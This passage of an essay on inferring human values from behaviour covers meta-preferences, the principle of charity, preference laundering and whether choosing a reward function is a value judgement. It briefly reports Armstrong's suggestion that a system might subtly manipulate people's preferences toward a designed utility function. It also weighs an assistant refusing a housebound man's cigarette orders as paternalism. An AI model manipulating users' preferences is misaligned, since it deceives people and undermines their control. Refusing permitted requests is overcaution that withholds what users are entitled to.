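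Suppose a smoker gives the pleasure of a cigarette a weight of 3 and his worry about his health a weight of 2, so smoking scores 3 − 2 = 1. He also wishes he cared less about the pleasure. If this wish halves the weight of pleasure, smoking scores 1.5 − 2 = −0.5, and a system using these scores would help him stop. If it reduces the weight by only a quarter, smoking scores 0.25, and the system would keep him supplied with cigarettes. Armstrong doesn't want meta-preferences like this one to override other preferences automatically. He thinks a vague wish to live up to some formal standard needn't overrule a strong love for a particular person. Somebody still has to decide how much a wish of a given strength should change the weights.

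Armstrong treats preferences about what sort of person to be as more fragile than preferences about the world. He suggests combining them with a smoothed version of the minimum instead of a sum, so that a great success in one respect can't easily make up for a disaster in another. Some people also have preferences about the procedure itself; a philosopher, for instance, may want simple preferences to count for more. Armstrong orders meta-preferences so that each can affect only those below it, and uses the standard method to combine the ones at the top. A preference that refers to itself, such as "all simple meta-preferences should count for less", doesn't fit this order, and he leaves the problem unsolved.

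The procedure removes preferences that rest on false beliefs. If a man wants to date someone because he wrongly thinks it would make him happy and respected, his utility function includes happiness and respect but not the relationship. The procedure keeps selfish or bigoted wishes, though, which is open to moral objection.

### Discovered or constructed

Even if the whole procedure worked, it might not find a reward function the smoker already had. In *Learning values, or defining them?*, Armstrong compares two questions. The first is whether there is a teapot between the orbits of Earth and Mars, which has an answer even if nobody ever finds the teapot. The second is whether Argentina properly beat England at the 1986 World Cup, when Diego Maradona scored one of the goals with his hand and the referee allowed it. Everyone already knows the relevant facts about that match, and people disagree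 only about the definition of winning.

Armstrong thinks that questions about a person's true reward are usually like the one about the football match. In such cases, neither the person's behaviour nor any other evidence would determine the reward. This changes how a researcher should respond to a flaw in a procedure. If there is a true reward, the flaw is an error to reduce, but if there isn't, the researcher has to ask whether the procedure is a good *definition* of what the person values.

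He illustrates the point with his own ranking of the *Star Wars* films, which didn't exist until he sat down to make it. In a different mood he would have put the films in a very different order, although he was always sure that *The Empire Strikes Back* was excellent and *The Phantom Menace* terrible. A person's values may be partly constructed in the same way. The smoker's love for his daughter would probably survive any reasonable procedure, but his view of cigarettes may depend on which procedure the designer uses.

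One of several objections in the comments on the agenda came from a reader who valued the existence of good conscious experiences but had no idea how to tell whether an arbitrary physical system was having any. The reader argued that people extend such preferences to new cases by doing philosophy, which standard machine learning can't yet do for them. Armstrong agreed that standard machine learning couldn't do this, but saw the difficulty as part of working out what the person's concepts refer to. His answer moves the problem to an earlier step without solving it.

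Another reader went further than Armstrong and held that preferences exist only in a model of a person. On this view, once designers have fixed the model and the procedure, the system has no "actual preferences" to check its answer against. Armstrong preferred to say that people have inconsistent preferences, and that the system should find a good approximation to them.

A third reader worried that many people have terrible meta-preferences, and that the procedure would lock in their values before anyone knew how to reason well about ethics. Armstrong replied that he would give such people's ordinary preferences more weight than their meta-preferences. That seems sensible, but it means the designer decides when a person's reflection is good enough to count.

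### Asking for reasons

A utility function records how much someone values each outcome, but not why. According to de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, this loses much of what a system needs to know. He gives the example of Miriam, who gets vaccinated against flu. A utility function can give being vaccinated a high number, and being free of flu another, but it can't express that she values the first because of the second. He proposes splitting the value of an outcome $o$ into two parts:

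$$V(o) = r(o) + \sum_i \text{Impact}(o, x_i)$$

The first part, $r(o)$, is what the outcome is worth in itself. The second adds up the difference that $o$ makes to the expected value of other outcomes $x_i$, according to the person's own beliefs. Suppose flu is worth −10 to Miriam, and she believes that the vaccine reduces her risk from 20% to 5%. Being vaccinated is then worth 0.15 × 10 = 1.5 to her, even though she gets nothing from the injection itself. If she learns that she is already immune, it is worth 0, but a system that had stored only the 1.5 would still book her a vaccination.

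The criticism applies to utility functions more than to reward functions. A reward of −10 for flu and 0 for vaccination, together with Miriam's beliefs about the risks, represents her reason for having the injection. De Font-Reaulx accepts that reinforcement learning with a model of the world has the basic tools to represent such reasons. But as Cao and colleagues showed, an observer can't separate immediate reward from later value using Miriam's behaviour alone. Asking her why she had the injection could help the observer tell them apart.

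Reasons also help with situations a person has never faced. De Font-Reaulx is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he has never met, doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom, because the cousin presumably wants to stay healthy. If the smoker says he smokes to get ten quiet minutes after dinner, a system could look for other ways to give him some peace.

But the smoker may be wrong about his reasons. Perhaps he smokes for the nicotine and came up with the explanation about ten quiet minutes afterwards. De Font-Reaulx adds that a sincere reason can rest on a false belief. He asks whether an AI should help someone smoke if they would stop once they knew what smoking did to their health, and leaves the question open.

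### Mistaken choices in welfare economics

Economists face a similar problem when they judge whether a policy makes people better off. They have traditionally assumed that people are better off with what they choose. This works only if people choose consistently, and behavioural economists have found many cases where they don't. In *Toward Choice-Theoretic Foundations for Behavioral Welfare Economics*, Bernheim and Rangel call the circumstances of a choice, as distinct from the options, *ancillary conditions*. Standard economics assumes these circumstances don't affect what people choose.

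In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2009) propose a rule that works without this assumption. Roughly, $x$ is better than $y$ for a person if she never chooses $y$ when $x$ is available. They prove that, under weak assumptions, the rankings contain no cycles. They also show that no other rule can make finer distinctions without overruling some of her choices.

Suppose that every morning the smoker turns down the chance to order a cigarette for the evening, and every evening he accepts one. The rule then doesn't rank smoking above or below not smoking. An economist could refine the ranking by leaving some choices out. Not smoking is better for him if the economist leaves out the evening choices, and smoking is better if the economist leaves out the morning ones, so the answer depends on which choices the economist decides to leave out.

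According to *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, an advantage of this approach is that it needs no unverifiable assumptions about people's underlying objectives. In IRL terms, it needs no planner. But it does assume that people's choices are generally good for them, which would be false of an anti-rational person.

Other economists try to reconstruct what people would have chosen if they had reasoned correctly. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) criticise this approach for implicitly treating a human being as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell, whose true preferences appear once the economist corrects for the shell. If no such agent exists, there may be no true preferences to recover. It isn't clear that the smoker would have any preference about cigarettes without cravings, habits, moods and tiredness.

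The philosopher Daniel Hausman questioned three criticisms he identified in Infante and colleagues' argument: that purified preferences have no basis in psychology, that there is little evidence about them, and that policy should help people to choose instead of satisfying preferences worked out on their behalf. In their reply, *'On the Econ within'*, Infante and colleagues acknowledged that Hausman doesn't fully endorse the approach they had criticised.

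A later defence, *The Econ within or the Econ above*, relies on a distinction between procedural rationality (how people reason) and structural rationality (whether their attitudes fit together). An economist can point out that the smoker's preferences conflict without supposing that a better reasoner inside him has already resolved the conflict. This avoids the inner agent, but the smoker could become consistent by giving up either cigarettes or his wish to stop.

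### What happens when people think again

One way to choose between consistent alternatives is to show people where their choices conflict and let them resolve the conflict. Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) use this method in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion* to separate preferences from mistakes. They show participants which of their choices conflict with the axioms of expected utility, the standard theory of rational choice under risk. They break each conflict into steps small enough to be self-evident, and let participants reconsider.

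A famous precedent for this method dates from 1952, when the economist Maurice Allais gave the statistician Leonard Savage two pairs of lotteries to choose between. The table shows choices of the same kind, with invented amounts. Each lottery has 100 tickets, and one of them wins.

| Option | Tickets 1–20 | Tickets 21–25 | Tickets 26–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice, safe | €10 | €10 | €10 |
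| First choice, risky | €14 | €0 | €10 |
| Second choice, safe | €10 | €10 | €0 |
| Second choice, risky | €14 | €0 | €0 |

Allais thought it reasonable to take the safe option in the first choice and the risky one in the second. Savage's *sure-thing principle* forbids this combination. Within each choice, tickets 26 to 100 pay the same whichever option a person takes, so they shouldn't affect her decision. Without those tickets, the two choices are identical. Savage picked the forbidden combination himself, then decided he had made a mistake and changed his answers.

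In 1974 Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky tested whether other people would do the same. They gave 29 participants an argument against whatever they had chosen, then asked them to choose again. Most didn't follow Savage, and violations of his principle remained the most common pattern. But the sample was small and the choices were hypothetical.

A recent experiment at Osnabrück repeated the test with 147 people who could win real money. The 60 who had broken the principle read an argument for it, and 32 of them then followed it. The 87 who had followed it read Allais's argument, and 33 of them then broke it. The share who broke the principle stayed at about 41%, although 44% of all participants had switched between following it and breaking it.

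Before reconsidering, the people who broke the principle were about evenly divided between Allais's combination and its reverse, which has no well-known argument in its favour. Afterwards, 50 people chose Allais's combination and only 11 chose the reverse. Reflection thus removed many of the choices that lacked a well-known argument, but it didn't settle the disagreement between Savage and Allais.

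In 2022, Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck obtained a result more favourable to Savage. They first asked people which general rules they wanted their choices to follow, and 83% picked the sure-thing principle. Three quarters of these people then broke it. When the researchers pointed out the conflict, 34% changed their choices and 16% gave up the rule. The result may depend on whether people first see the principle as a general rule or as an argument about particular lottery tickets, but nobody has yet compared the two methods.

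Changing the order of questions, a much smaller prompt than an argument, can also change people's answers. In a 1947 survey, 23% of Americans said labour unions should be allowed to contribute to political campaigns when that question came first, but only 16% did when it followed the same question about businesses. Support for contributions by businesses rose from 14% to 24% when that question came second. Howard Schuman and Jacob Ludwig suggested in 1983 that the first question reminded people to treat both sides alike. Stark, Silber and colleagues (2018), in *Generalization of Classic Question Order Effects Across Cultures*, repeated the experiment in the United States and nine other countries. They found the effect where the conditions for this explanation held, and it was no weaker among more educated people.

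The second answer may be more considered rather than distorted, because the people giving it had just been thinking about fairness. Other order effects are harder to defend this way. In 1979, Americans' support for legal abortion for a married woman who wants no more children was about 13 percentage points lower when a question about abortion for a serious birth defect came first. Psychologists suggested that wanting no more children seemed a weak reason next to a birth defect, but Stark and colleagues also found the effect in some countries where this explanation shouldn't apply.

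These surveys compared separate groups of people, so they don't show anyone changing their mind. Many respondents had also probably given the topics little thought. A wish to stop smoking that has lasted ten years may be much steadier than their answers.

### Evidence or authority

A system can treat the smoker's reflection as evidence about his reward, or it can let his reflection decide. If his regret is evidence, it changes the probabilities of the pairs, but other evidence can outweigh it, and the observer has to estimate how often such regret is accurate. If his reflection decides, the system acts on whatever he concludes, without estimating how accurate he is. Someone still has to choose which of his conclusions counts, since he may want to quit at breakfast and change his mind after dinner.

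Asking him which conclusion to trust leads to a regress, because he has to answer that question at some time of day too. At breakfast he may trust his morning self, and after dinner his evening self. Asking which of these answers to trust would raise the same problem. Armstrong stops the regress by allowing only short hypothetical questions and fixing the method that combines the highest meta-preferences. Bernheim and Rangel stop it by counting every choice and leaving options unranked when the choices conflict. These are also normative assumptions, and the designer or economist makes them before the person has reflected on anything.

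The regress doesn't matter when every reasonable way of asking gives the same answer. If the smoker says he wants to see his daughter whether he is asked at breakfast or after dinner, and no matter who has been talking to him, a designer doesn't need to decide which answer has authority. Asking under several conditions is a practical way to find such cases. When the answers differ, the system could leave things as they are, but then the smoker's cigarettes would stay in his cupboard.

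Whether a person's judgement is evidence or has authority matters most when they reject the system's conclusion. Armstrong expects that if a machine told people what they really preferred, they would almost inevitably say no, partly because a machine had told them. He suggests involving them in constructing the utility function, and adds that if the function seemed safe enough, we might want the system to manipulate their preferences subtly towards it. A commenter objected that people who found out would trust the system less, and that it should let them change the function instead. If the smoker's "no" is only evidence, the system could have good grounds for thinking him wrong and might try to change his mind, but if it has authority, the system has to accept it even when it can predict better than he can what he would later regret.

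## Judging the candidates by moral standards

Other people also have opinions about what the smoker ought to want, and a designer can use those opinions in two ways. The designer can treat them as evidence of what he does want. Most people want to be healthy, and it is reasonable to want it, so the designer guesses that the smoker wants it too. That guess may be wrong, and watching him may expose the error. The designer can also use people's opinions to limit what a system may pursue. A designer who knows that a customer enjoys humiliating his colleagues can still refuse to build a system that helps him do it. Nothing the customer does can refute this limit, because it isn't a claim about what he wants, but it may be unfair or too strict.

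### A man who gives in company

Suppose a man walks past a homeless woman outside the station with his colleagues every evening, and on 95% of evenings he gives her €10. If he is a Boltzmann planner with β = 1 and keeping the money is worth 2 points to him, giving must be worth 5, because a 3-point gap produces a 95% chance of giving. At least three reward functions would explain the 5 points.

| Reward function | What earns him 5 points | Gives in company | Gives alone |
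|---|---|---|---|
| Concern | The woman has €10 more | 95% | 95% |
| Reputation | His colleagues see him give | 95% | 12% |
| Spite | A colleague who can't afford to give feels ashamed | 95% | 12% |

These rewards are behaviourally equivalent under the Boltzmann planner as long as the same colleagues are with him. But if his banking app offers to make anonymous gifts on his behalf, each gift is worth 5 − 2 = 3 points to him under the concern reward and −2 under the other two. The app should therefore make the gift only if it considers the concern reward more than 40% likely, and it cannot determine whether that is so by observing him in company, however many evenings it observes.

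Somebody who thinks well of people might put the probability at 80%, and the app would give. A lower figure may be more accurate. If a survey found that 70% of people who give in company do it to be seen, the app would have grounds for using 30%, and it would keep the money. The man's own behaviour would be the best evidence. If he walks past the woman alone one evening without giving, the 80% falls to about 18%. The observer would have to watch him secretly, though, because a man who gives to be seen might also give if he noticed the observer.

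### Lewis's principle of charity

In *Radical Interpretation* (1974), the philosopher David Lewis imagines having every physical fact about a man called Karl, including how he would move in other circumstances, and asks how those facts determine what Karl believes, desires and means. Lewis proposes six principles, two of which bear directly on desires. The *Rationalization Principle* requires Karl's beliefs and desires to give him good reasons for what he does. Lewis spells this out as maximising expected utility, which in IRL terms is the optimal planner. The *Principle of Charity* requires an interpreter to represent Karl as believing what he ought to believe and desiring what he ought to desire. Lewis accepts that interpreters will apply their own standards here, and asks whether they should instead go by an opinion they don't hold.

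Lewis prefers a version of charity that allows for the life Karl has led, rather than one that simply gives him the interpreter's own desires. On this version, some shared set of basic values should produce roughly our desires when combined with our beliefs, and roughly Karl's when combined with his. If Karl has good reason to think that a bottle of poison is medicine, the interpreter should take him to want to get well and to be mistaken about the bottle. The match only has to be approximate, because upbringing can also change basic values, as it would if Karl had learned to like raw eel.

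Lewis returned to the problem in *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), where he shows why a good fit with behaviour isn't enough. He describes an interpretation by two functions. $C$ gives the probability that the person assigns to each way the world might be, and $V$ gives how desirable he finds it. After evidence $E$, the value of an action $B$ to him is

$$\sum_{w} C(w \mid E, B)\,V(w)$$

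and the interpretation fits if he always does something with the highest value. Now take two possible worlds that differ only in something he will never find out. After the man at the station gives his €10, the woman may buy food, or a thief may take the money round the corner. Suppose he thinks food is 90% likely and values it at 6, and values the theft at −4. The gift is then worth 0.9 × 6 − 0.1 × 4 = 5 points to him. If we exchange both the probabilities and the values, he thinks a theft is 90% likely and values it at 6, while the food has a probability of 10% and a value of −4. The total is still 5, and he still gives on the same evenings.

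Lewis argues that an interpreter can turn any sensible interpretation into a perverse one by swapping worlds like this. We could do something similar with the café's two dishes by moving reward between outcomes with known odds. Here the observer is also unsure what the man believes about the odds, and so has even less information.

Charity rules out interpreting the man as hoping for thieves. Lewis's example is someone who appears to want a long life. His behaviour would also fit a desire for a long life unless he was born on a Monday, and in that case for a life lasting an even number of weeks. If he knows that he was born on a Tuesday, both desires would lead him to the same choices. Lewis holds that some properties are objectively more natural than others, and that being charitable means presuming that people's desires concern fairly natural ones. A person can want something stranger,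 but the ordinary interpretation stands unless he says, thinks or does something that counts against it.

This comes close to a simplicity prior in a language whose basic words stand for natural properties. It would count heavily against the greedy pair, because the actions it rewards have nothing in common except that the smoker does them. The anti-greedy pair breaks the Rationalization Principle. Somebody has to choose the language for a simplicity prior, but Lewis can reply that nobody chooses which properties are natural. Engineers would still need a list of natural properties, and they could disagree about what belongs on it.

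Lewis also accepts that some questions about desire have no single answer. He mentions a compulsive thief whose desires are so confused that no interpretation satisfies every principle, and several compromises are about equally good. The evening smoker could be a similar case. But if somebody proved that two quite different interpretations satisfied every known principle perfectly, Lewis would conclude that a principle was still missing.

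### What charity can do for the app

We can't use naturalness to choose between concern and reputation, because both are ordinary things to want. The wider part of charity, which is about what it is reasonable to want, might favour concern, but even that depends on the man's history. If he grew up in a town where getting work depended on having a good name, it would be reasonable for him to want people to see him give.

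Lewis's database also contains what the man would do alone, so for Lewis the concern and reputation rewards don't fit the facts equally well. The app doesn't have that data. If it assumes concern because nobody has seen him alone, it is using charity to guess at missing data, which is not what Lewis used charity for. Lewis thinks the presumption in favour of natural desires is part of what makes a mental state a desire for one thing and not another, rather than a daring assumption that people make about each other without evidence. The app's guess about the man's motives is a daring assumption, so it needs evidence.

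Some of that evidence can come from other people. Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, admitted that he had stated his problem too individualistically, as if Karl were the only one of his kind. For the app, records of what similar people do when alone are more useful than a general belief that people are good.

### Which differences can be reasons

So far the candidates have all described the man's options in the same way. An observer who is also allowed to redescribe the options can explain any behaviour. The philosopher John Broome discusses this problem in *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993). A Humean, in Broome's sense, believes that no single preference is irrational, not even preferring the destruction of the world to a scratched finger. A moderate Humean adds that some combinations of preferences are irrational. The standard example is a cycle, such as preferring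 tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea.

Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, reconstructs the argument through a man called Maurice. Given two options at a time, Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. He appears to be going round in a circle. He explains that turning down the mountains to stay at home would make him look like a coward, while turning down Rome would not. So there are really two ways of staying at home, and his ranking is

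$$\text{home when offered Rome} \succ \text{Rome} \succ \text{mountains} \succ \text{home when offered mountains}$$

which contains no cycle.

Maurice's explanation seems fair, but anyone can remove any cycle of preferences in the same way, by treating an option as a different outcome whenever the alternatives are different. The ban on cycles then rules out nothing, so Broome concludes that there must be a limit on which differences count. One possible limit is to treat two outcomes as distinct only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one of them. The other is to let the observer distinguish outcomes freely, but require the person to be indifferent between them unless the difference gives a reason for preference. Under either limit, some preferences are irrational in themselves, so a moderate Humean can accept neither.

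In IRL terms, the set of available options is a state and the choice is an action. Maurice is then consistent under the greedy pair's reward, $R_\pi$. Assuming that a person plans optimally therefore has consequences only if something restricts what the reward may depend on.

The philosopher James Dreier tried to defend the moderate Humean by letting Maurice determine the restriction. On Dreier's view, Maurice is rational if he cares about the relation between staying at home and the mountains he turned down, and irrational if he just hadn't noticed the cycle. The test is an imaginary choice between mountaineering and staying at home after being offered Rome, and Maurice passes if he would prefer staying at home. Mamou objects with the case of Mauricette, who makes the same three choices for another reason. She loves skiing and Rome, but being in Rome when she could have stayed at home makes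 her homesick. Her reason concerns being in Rome, so Dreier's question about staying at home may not reveal it, although her choices seem just as reasonable as Maurice's.

Mamou concludes that decision theory assumes the options are described in a way that includes everything the person cares about, and that it can't be used to check whether they are. This defends the moderate Humean's position, because the theory never had to supply the description. But it doesn't help an observer who has only the behaviour and is trying to find the description. The observer can rely on Maurice's own judgement by asking him, or can decide what a sensible person might care about.

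Whether the man at the station gives depends on whether anyone is watching. An observer who did not count this difference would see him give on some evenings and not on others, and would attribute the refusals to error. An observer who counted every difference could explain each refusal by the colour of the woman's coat. Most people would accept an audience or spite as a possible reason, but not the coat. Broome's limits concern what it is rational to prefer, and a cruel preference can be intelligible. A designer who removed spite from the candidates because it is wicked would be going beyond Broome's argument.

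### Named values as the parts of a reward

The same decision about what can count as a reason has to be made when a designer builds a reward function out of moral values. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from a list of named values that somebody has already identified as relevant. Each value $v_i$ gets its own reward function $R_{v_i}$, which measures how well a step serves that value. The reward function of person $j$ is a weighted sum:

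$$R_j(s,a) = \sum_i w_{ij}\,R_{v_i}(s,a), \qquad w_{ij} \ge 0$$

The method learns what each value means separately from how much weight each person gives it. First, experts compare courses of action with respect to one value at a time, and a neural network learns from these comparisons what a value such as sustainability means in this setting. The method then estimates each person's weights from their choices. It treats the meaning of each value as the same for everyone, so people differ only in their weights.

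Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues illustrate this with a driver and two routes. The route through the city scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, and the motorway scores −2.1 and −1.2. A driver who gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability scores the city at −5.6 and the motorway at −5.4. She takes the motorway, even though she cares more about efficiency and the city route is more efficient. An observer who works backwards from her choice learns only that she weights efficiency less than about 2.7 times as heavily as sustainability. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues also point out that the weights depend on the units. If the sustainability scores used units half the size, the same driver's weights would be 4 to 1 instead of 2 to 1, and she would seem to care less about the environment.

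Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested the method in two simulations. In the first, about firefighters, the hard part is learning what the values mean. In the second, which uses a road network inspired by Shanghai's, the weights are hard to learn because the values are correlated. If the fastest road is usually also the cleanest, a driver who takes it could be following either value. The researchers leave testing how well the model represents real people's decisions to later work.

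They acknowledge that a shared meaning is a strong assumption, since some people understand fairness as balanced give and take and others as an equal division of the work. The method also can't represent anyone who wants to act against a value, such as a driver who enjoys pollution, because the lowest possible weight is zero, which means indifference.

If a designer applied this method to the man at the station with only two values, generosity and thrift, it would label him generous whatever his motive, because nothing else on the list could explain the gifts. Adding reputation as a third value would make his motive ambiguous again, since other people see any generous act he does in company. The method could never infer spite, because spite would need a negative weight on his colleague's feelings and the constraint rules out negative weights. The constraint therefore keeps a system from learning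 to be cruel on somebody's behalf, but it also makes the method describe a cruel man as kind.

### Leaving out antisocial preferences

A designer can also openly filter out preferences while accepting that the person has them. Armstrong's procedure for constructing a utility function kept a person's bigoted wishes, but the economist John Harsanyi would have removed them. In *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977), Harsanyi argued that a good society maximises the satisfaction of its members' preferences, but he would first replace the preferences people show with those they would have if they knew the facts, reasoned carefully and were in a suitable frame of mind. He also excluded preferences based on sadism, envy, resentment and malice. He argued that utilitarians care about other people's preferences out of goodwill, which doesn't oblige anyone to help one person hurt another.

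The exclusion matters because hostile preferences can together outweigh the harm to their target. If ten onlookers each get 1 point from seeing the poorer colleague embarrassed, and he loses 8 points, the embarrassment raises the total by 2. If the onlookers' malicious gains are excluded, it lowers the total by 8. A personal assistant needs such a rule even more, because it maximises one person's reward and doesn't count the colleague's loss.

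According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), few people think that well-being consists in satisfying just any preference, but a number of authors defend refined versions of the view. The political philosopher Robert Goodin called this refining "laundering" in his 1986 essay *Laundering Preferences*. He distinguished filters on inputs, which keep some preferences out of the calculation, from filters on outputs, such as rights, which forbid certain results however many people want them. He also thought that people launder their own preferences when they have to defend them in public. The man at the station may be doing something similar every evening, in which case the app has only ever had data on his laundered preferences.

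An input filter needs to know which part of a person's reward is malicious, and behaviour may not show it. A designer can also build the filter in two ways, with different results. Suppose the app gives the concern reward a probability of 30%, reputation 30% and spite 40%. If the designer deletes the spite reward, the other two rise to 50% each. Concern is now above the 40% threshold, so the app starts making anonymous gifts. If the designer keeps the spite reward and removes only the 5 points it gives for the colleague's shame, an anonymous gift is still worth −2 points under that reward. The gift's average value is then 0.3 × 3 − 0.7 × 2 = −0.5, so the app keeps the money.

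Deleting the candidate turned a moral objection to spite into a belief that the man is probably not spiteful. Inferring his motive first and filtering afterwards avoids this mistake. Filtering the app's outputs also avoids it, and works without inferring his motive. For example, the app could refuse to announce gifts in front of people who can't afford to give them.

Harsanyi's filter doesn't exclude the reputation reward, because vanity isn't malicious. If the app's job is to serve the man and he gives for the sake of his reputation, it should look for gifts that carry his name. Somebody could instead ask the app to act on the best motive the man might have, and it would then send the woman €10 anonymously, leaving him 2 points worse off. That may be an excellent use of €10, but the app would be serving her with his money, and calling the concern reward "his" would hide this.

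### Flattery, disagreement and paternalism

One objection to using moral judgement as a guide is that it makes observers think too well of people. In *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, the philosopher Adrian Piper describes a case in which anything Karl does trivially confirms both Charity and Rationalization, so the two principles organise the data without helping anyone understand him. The app could make the same mistake by excusing every evening on which the man walked past alone, on the grounds that he was in a hurry or had no change. In *Radical Misinterpretation*, Elliott attributes several common objections to Lewis's theory to misunderstandings of how it is supposed to work, but an engineer who borrows only the principle of charity can't rely on the rest of the theory to answer such objections.

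The practical reply is to decide in advance what would count against the kind interpretation. The app does this when one refusal lowers its probability for that interpretation from 80% to 18%. Thinking badly of people can be just as wrong as thinking well of them. The man loses 3 points if the app misses a gift he wanted to make, and 2 if it makes one he didn't want. At even odds the app should therefore give, and it can do so without believing he is kind. A filter avoids the objection about flattery, provided it removes terms from a reward and not candidates from the list.

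Moral disagreement is a problem for both uses. An observer from a place where decent people give in secret may see the man's public gifts as vanity, while an observer from a place where the well-off have a duty to set an example may see them as conscience. They would infer different rewards from the same evenings. A chapter of Piper's book, *The Belief-Desire Model of Motivation*, discusses whether we ever understand other people on their own terms or always fit their behaviour to our own preconceptions. Lewis's allowance for the life a person has led partly answers the problem. The guide also has a better answer, because the two observers predict different things when the man is alone, and at least one of them will turn out to be wrong.

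Such predictions cannot settle a dispute about a filter. Two people may agree that the man is vain and still disagree about whether a system should help him show off. Nearly everyone would exclude sadism, but envy is harder to judge. A low-paid worker may resent her manager's bonus out of envy or out of a sense of justice, and whoever classifies her preference decides whether it counts. Keeping the list of exclusions short limits the harm from such disagreements but does not remove them, and designers who want a longer list need a fair procedure for deciding what to add.

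Paternalism means overriding somebody's wishes for his own good, so the charge fits some filters and not others. Harsanyi's exclusion of malice protects other people, so the man at the station can't call it paternalistic. His other correction, which replaces people's actual preferences with better informed ones, is more open to the charge. A filter that removed the smoker's wish for cigarettes because smoking is bad for him would be paternalistic. A guide that led the system to conclude he didn't want them would at least be meant to serve his wishes, but if the conclusion was wrong and the system acted on it, he would still go without his cigarettes. He might mind that more, since the system would also be telling him that this was what he wanted.

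One reply is that refusing to help someone is different from stopping him. A shopping assistant that won't order cigarettes leaves the smoker free to walk to the tobacconist, and human shop assistants sometimes refuse such requests too. The strength of this reply depends on what other ways he has to get cigarettes. If he is housebound and the assistant places all his orders, its refusal works as a ban, and the designer needs the same justification as anyone else who takes away an adult's cigarettes.

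## Whether selecting a reward is itself an alignment decision

A designer who refuses to let an assistant order a housebound man's cigarettes is making a moral decision, and probably knows it. A designer whose software infers that the man doesn't want cigarettes may think she has only analysed some data. He goes without his cigarettes either way. The case for saying that the second designer has also decided what the system should be aligned to rests on four premises:

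1. The data, together with the assumptions that everyone involved accepts, leave at least two reward functions.
2. The system would act differently in its deployment environment depending on which one it used.
3. The difference matters to somebody.
4. No evidence available before the system acts can settle which one is right.

According to the argument, if all four hold, any rule that picks a reward also decides a question of value. The choice is then *value-laden*, meaning nobody can justify it without judging what is good, right or important.

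The conclusion doesn't quite follow. Suppose somebody has to guess whether a coin under a cup shows heads. The evidence doesn't settle it, but the guess isn't a value judgement. If wrongly guessing heads would cost a stranger her savings, and wrongly guessing tails would cost her nothing, the guesser should say tails. That choice rests on a judgement about her savings. The argument therefore needs the further premise that the system has to do something, even if it only waits. That is true of any system in use, so somebody has to consider which mistake would be worse. If an unnoticed default takes the place of that judgement, nothing justifies the result.

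### Four test cases

Recording the commuter's journeys in minutes instead of tens of minutes multiplies her time reward by ten. Her best route stays the same, so the second premise fails. Armstrong and Mindermann call this kind of ambiguity unproblematic because rescaling leaves the order of her preferences unchanged.

The units of a reward function start to matter when a system adds up the rewards of two people. Suppose the commuter shares a car with her neighbour, and having it on Sunday is worth 3 points to her and 2 to him, so the system gives it to her. If he is an optimal planner, doubling his reward function would explain his behaviour equally well, but he would then get the car. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that any comparison of how good an outcome is for different people needs its own normative justification.

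The fourth premise fails if the system can ask the person what she wants. At the café, one honest answer from the commuter would show whether she wants the surprise dish today. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) applies this idea to a robot that detects which features of a task the teaching data leave underspecified, corrects its estimate of the person's reward, and directs her attention to those features when it asks what she prefers. When the system can ask such a question, it would be a mistake to settle the matter by moral judgement.

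The evening smoker's case satisfies all four premises if nobody assumes anything about his planner. The designer might try to avoid the conclusion by pointing out that the first premise allows "assumptions that everyone involved accepts". If everyone agrees that a craving can override a man's judgement, and that this man's regret is sincere, perhaps only the urge-driven explanation is left. But even if everyone agrees to treat his craving as an interference and not as one of his desires, that is still a judgement about which of his motives should count, not an observation.

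The public giver is harder to classify. His motive is an ordinary fact, and watching him when he is alone would help to establish it, but the app has to decide tonight whether to make the gift. Its 40% threshold for concern is based only on the 3 points he gains from an anonymous gift he wants and the 2 he loses from one he doesn't. If the designer also counts the woman's €10 as worth 1 point, a gift he wants gains 4 points in all, one he doesn't want loses only 1, and the threshold falls to 20%. If concern is 30% likely, an app with the 40% threshold keeps the money and one with the 20% threshold gives it away. Both use the same estimate of the man's motive and differ only in whether they count the woman's benefit.

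| Choice | Kind | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes or tens of minutes, for one person | Conventional | The system does the same thing either way |
| How to weigh her rewards against her neighbour's | Value-laden | Their behaviour doesn't put them on a common scale |
| Whether she wants the surprise dish | Empirical | She can say |
| Why the man gives | Empirical | His behaviour when alone is evidence |
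| How likely concern must be before the app gives | Value-laden | It depends on whose losses count, and how much |
| Whether the smoker's craving is a desire or an interference | At least partly value-laden | People can agree on all his behaviour and still disagree |

A single setting can combine all three kinds. Capping the commuter's liking for fish at 10 points is partly a choice of units, partly a claim about people's tastes, and partly a decision about how much disappointment to risk on her behalf.

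### Two gaps between behaviour and action

Armstrong and Mindermann treat the person's reward function as an "ought" in their comparison with Hume, but this conflates inferring what the smoker wants from what he does with deciding what a system should do about it. Hume was concerned with the second step. The first requires assumptions, but they aren't ethical ones, just as a doctor who infers an infection from a fever relies on assumptions about how infections cause fevers. Even a perfect model of the smoker's planner would only show what he wants, which doesn't settle what the system should do. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, makes the same distinction when he argues that IRL doesn't avoid moral evaluation. People can be mistaken in what they do and believe, so a system can't become ethical just by learning from their choices. Somebody still has to decide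 whose behaviour it should learn from, and whether to leave out people who behave appallingly.

Still, the comparison with Hume has some merit. Calling a planner biased means saying that the person should have chosen differently by some standard, so ethical disagreements can enter through the planner. And if Armstrong is right that people partly construct their values when somebody asks about them, an observer may have no hidden fact to find, whereas the doctor does. Choosing an assumption would then mean choosing what to count as good for the smoker, in order to act on it. The doctor is probably the better comparison for wishes as settled as the smoker's love for his daughter, but Hume may be the better one for his cigarettes.

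### How much evidence is enough

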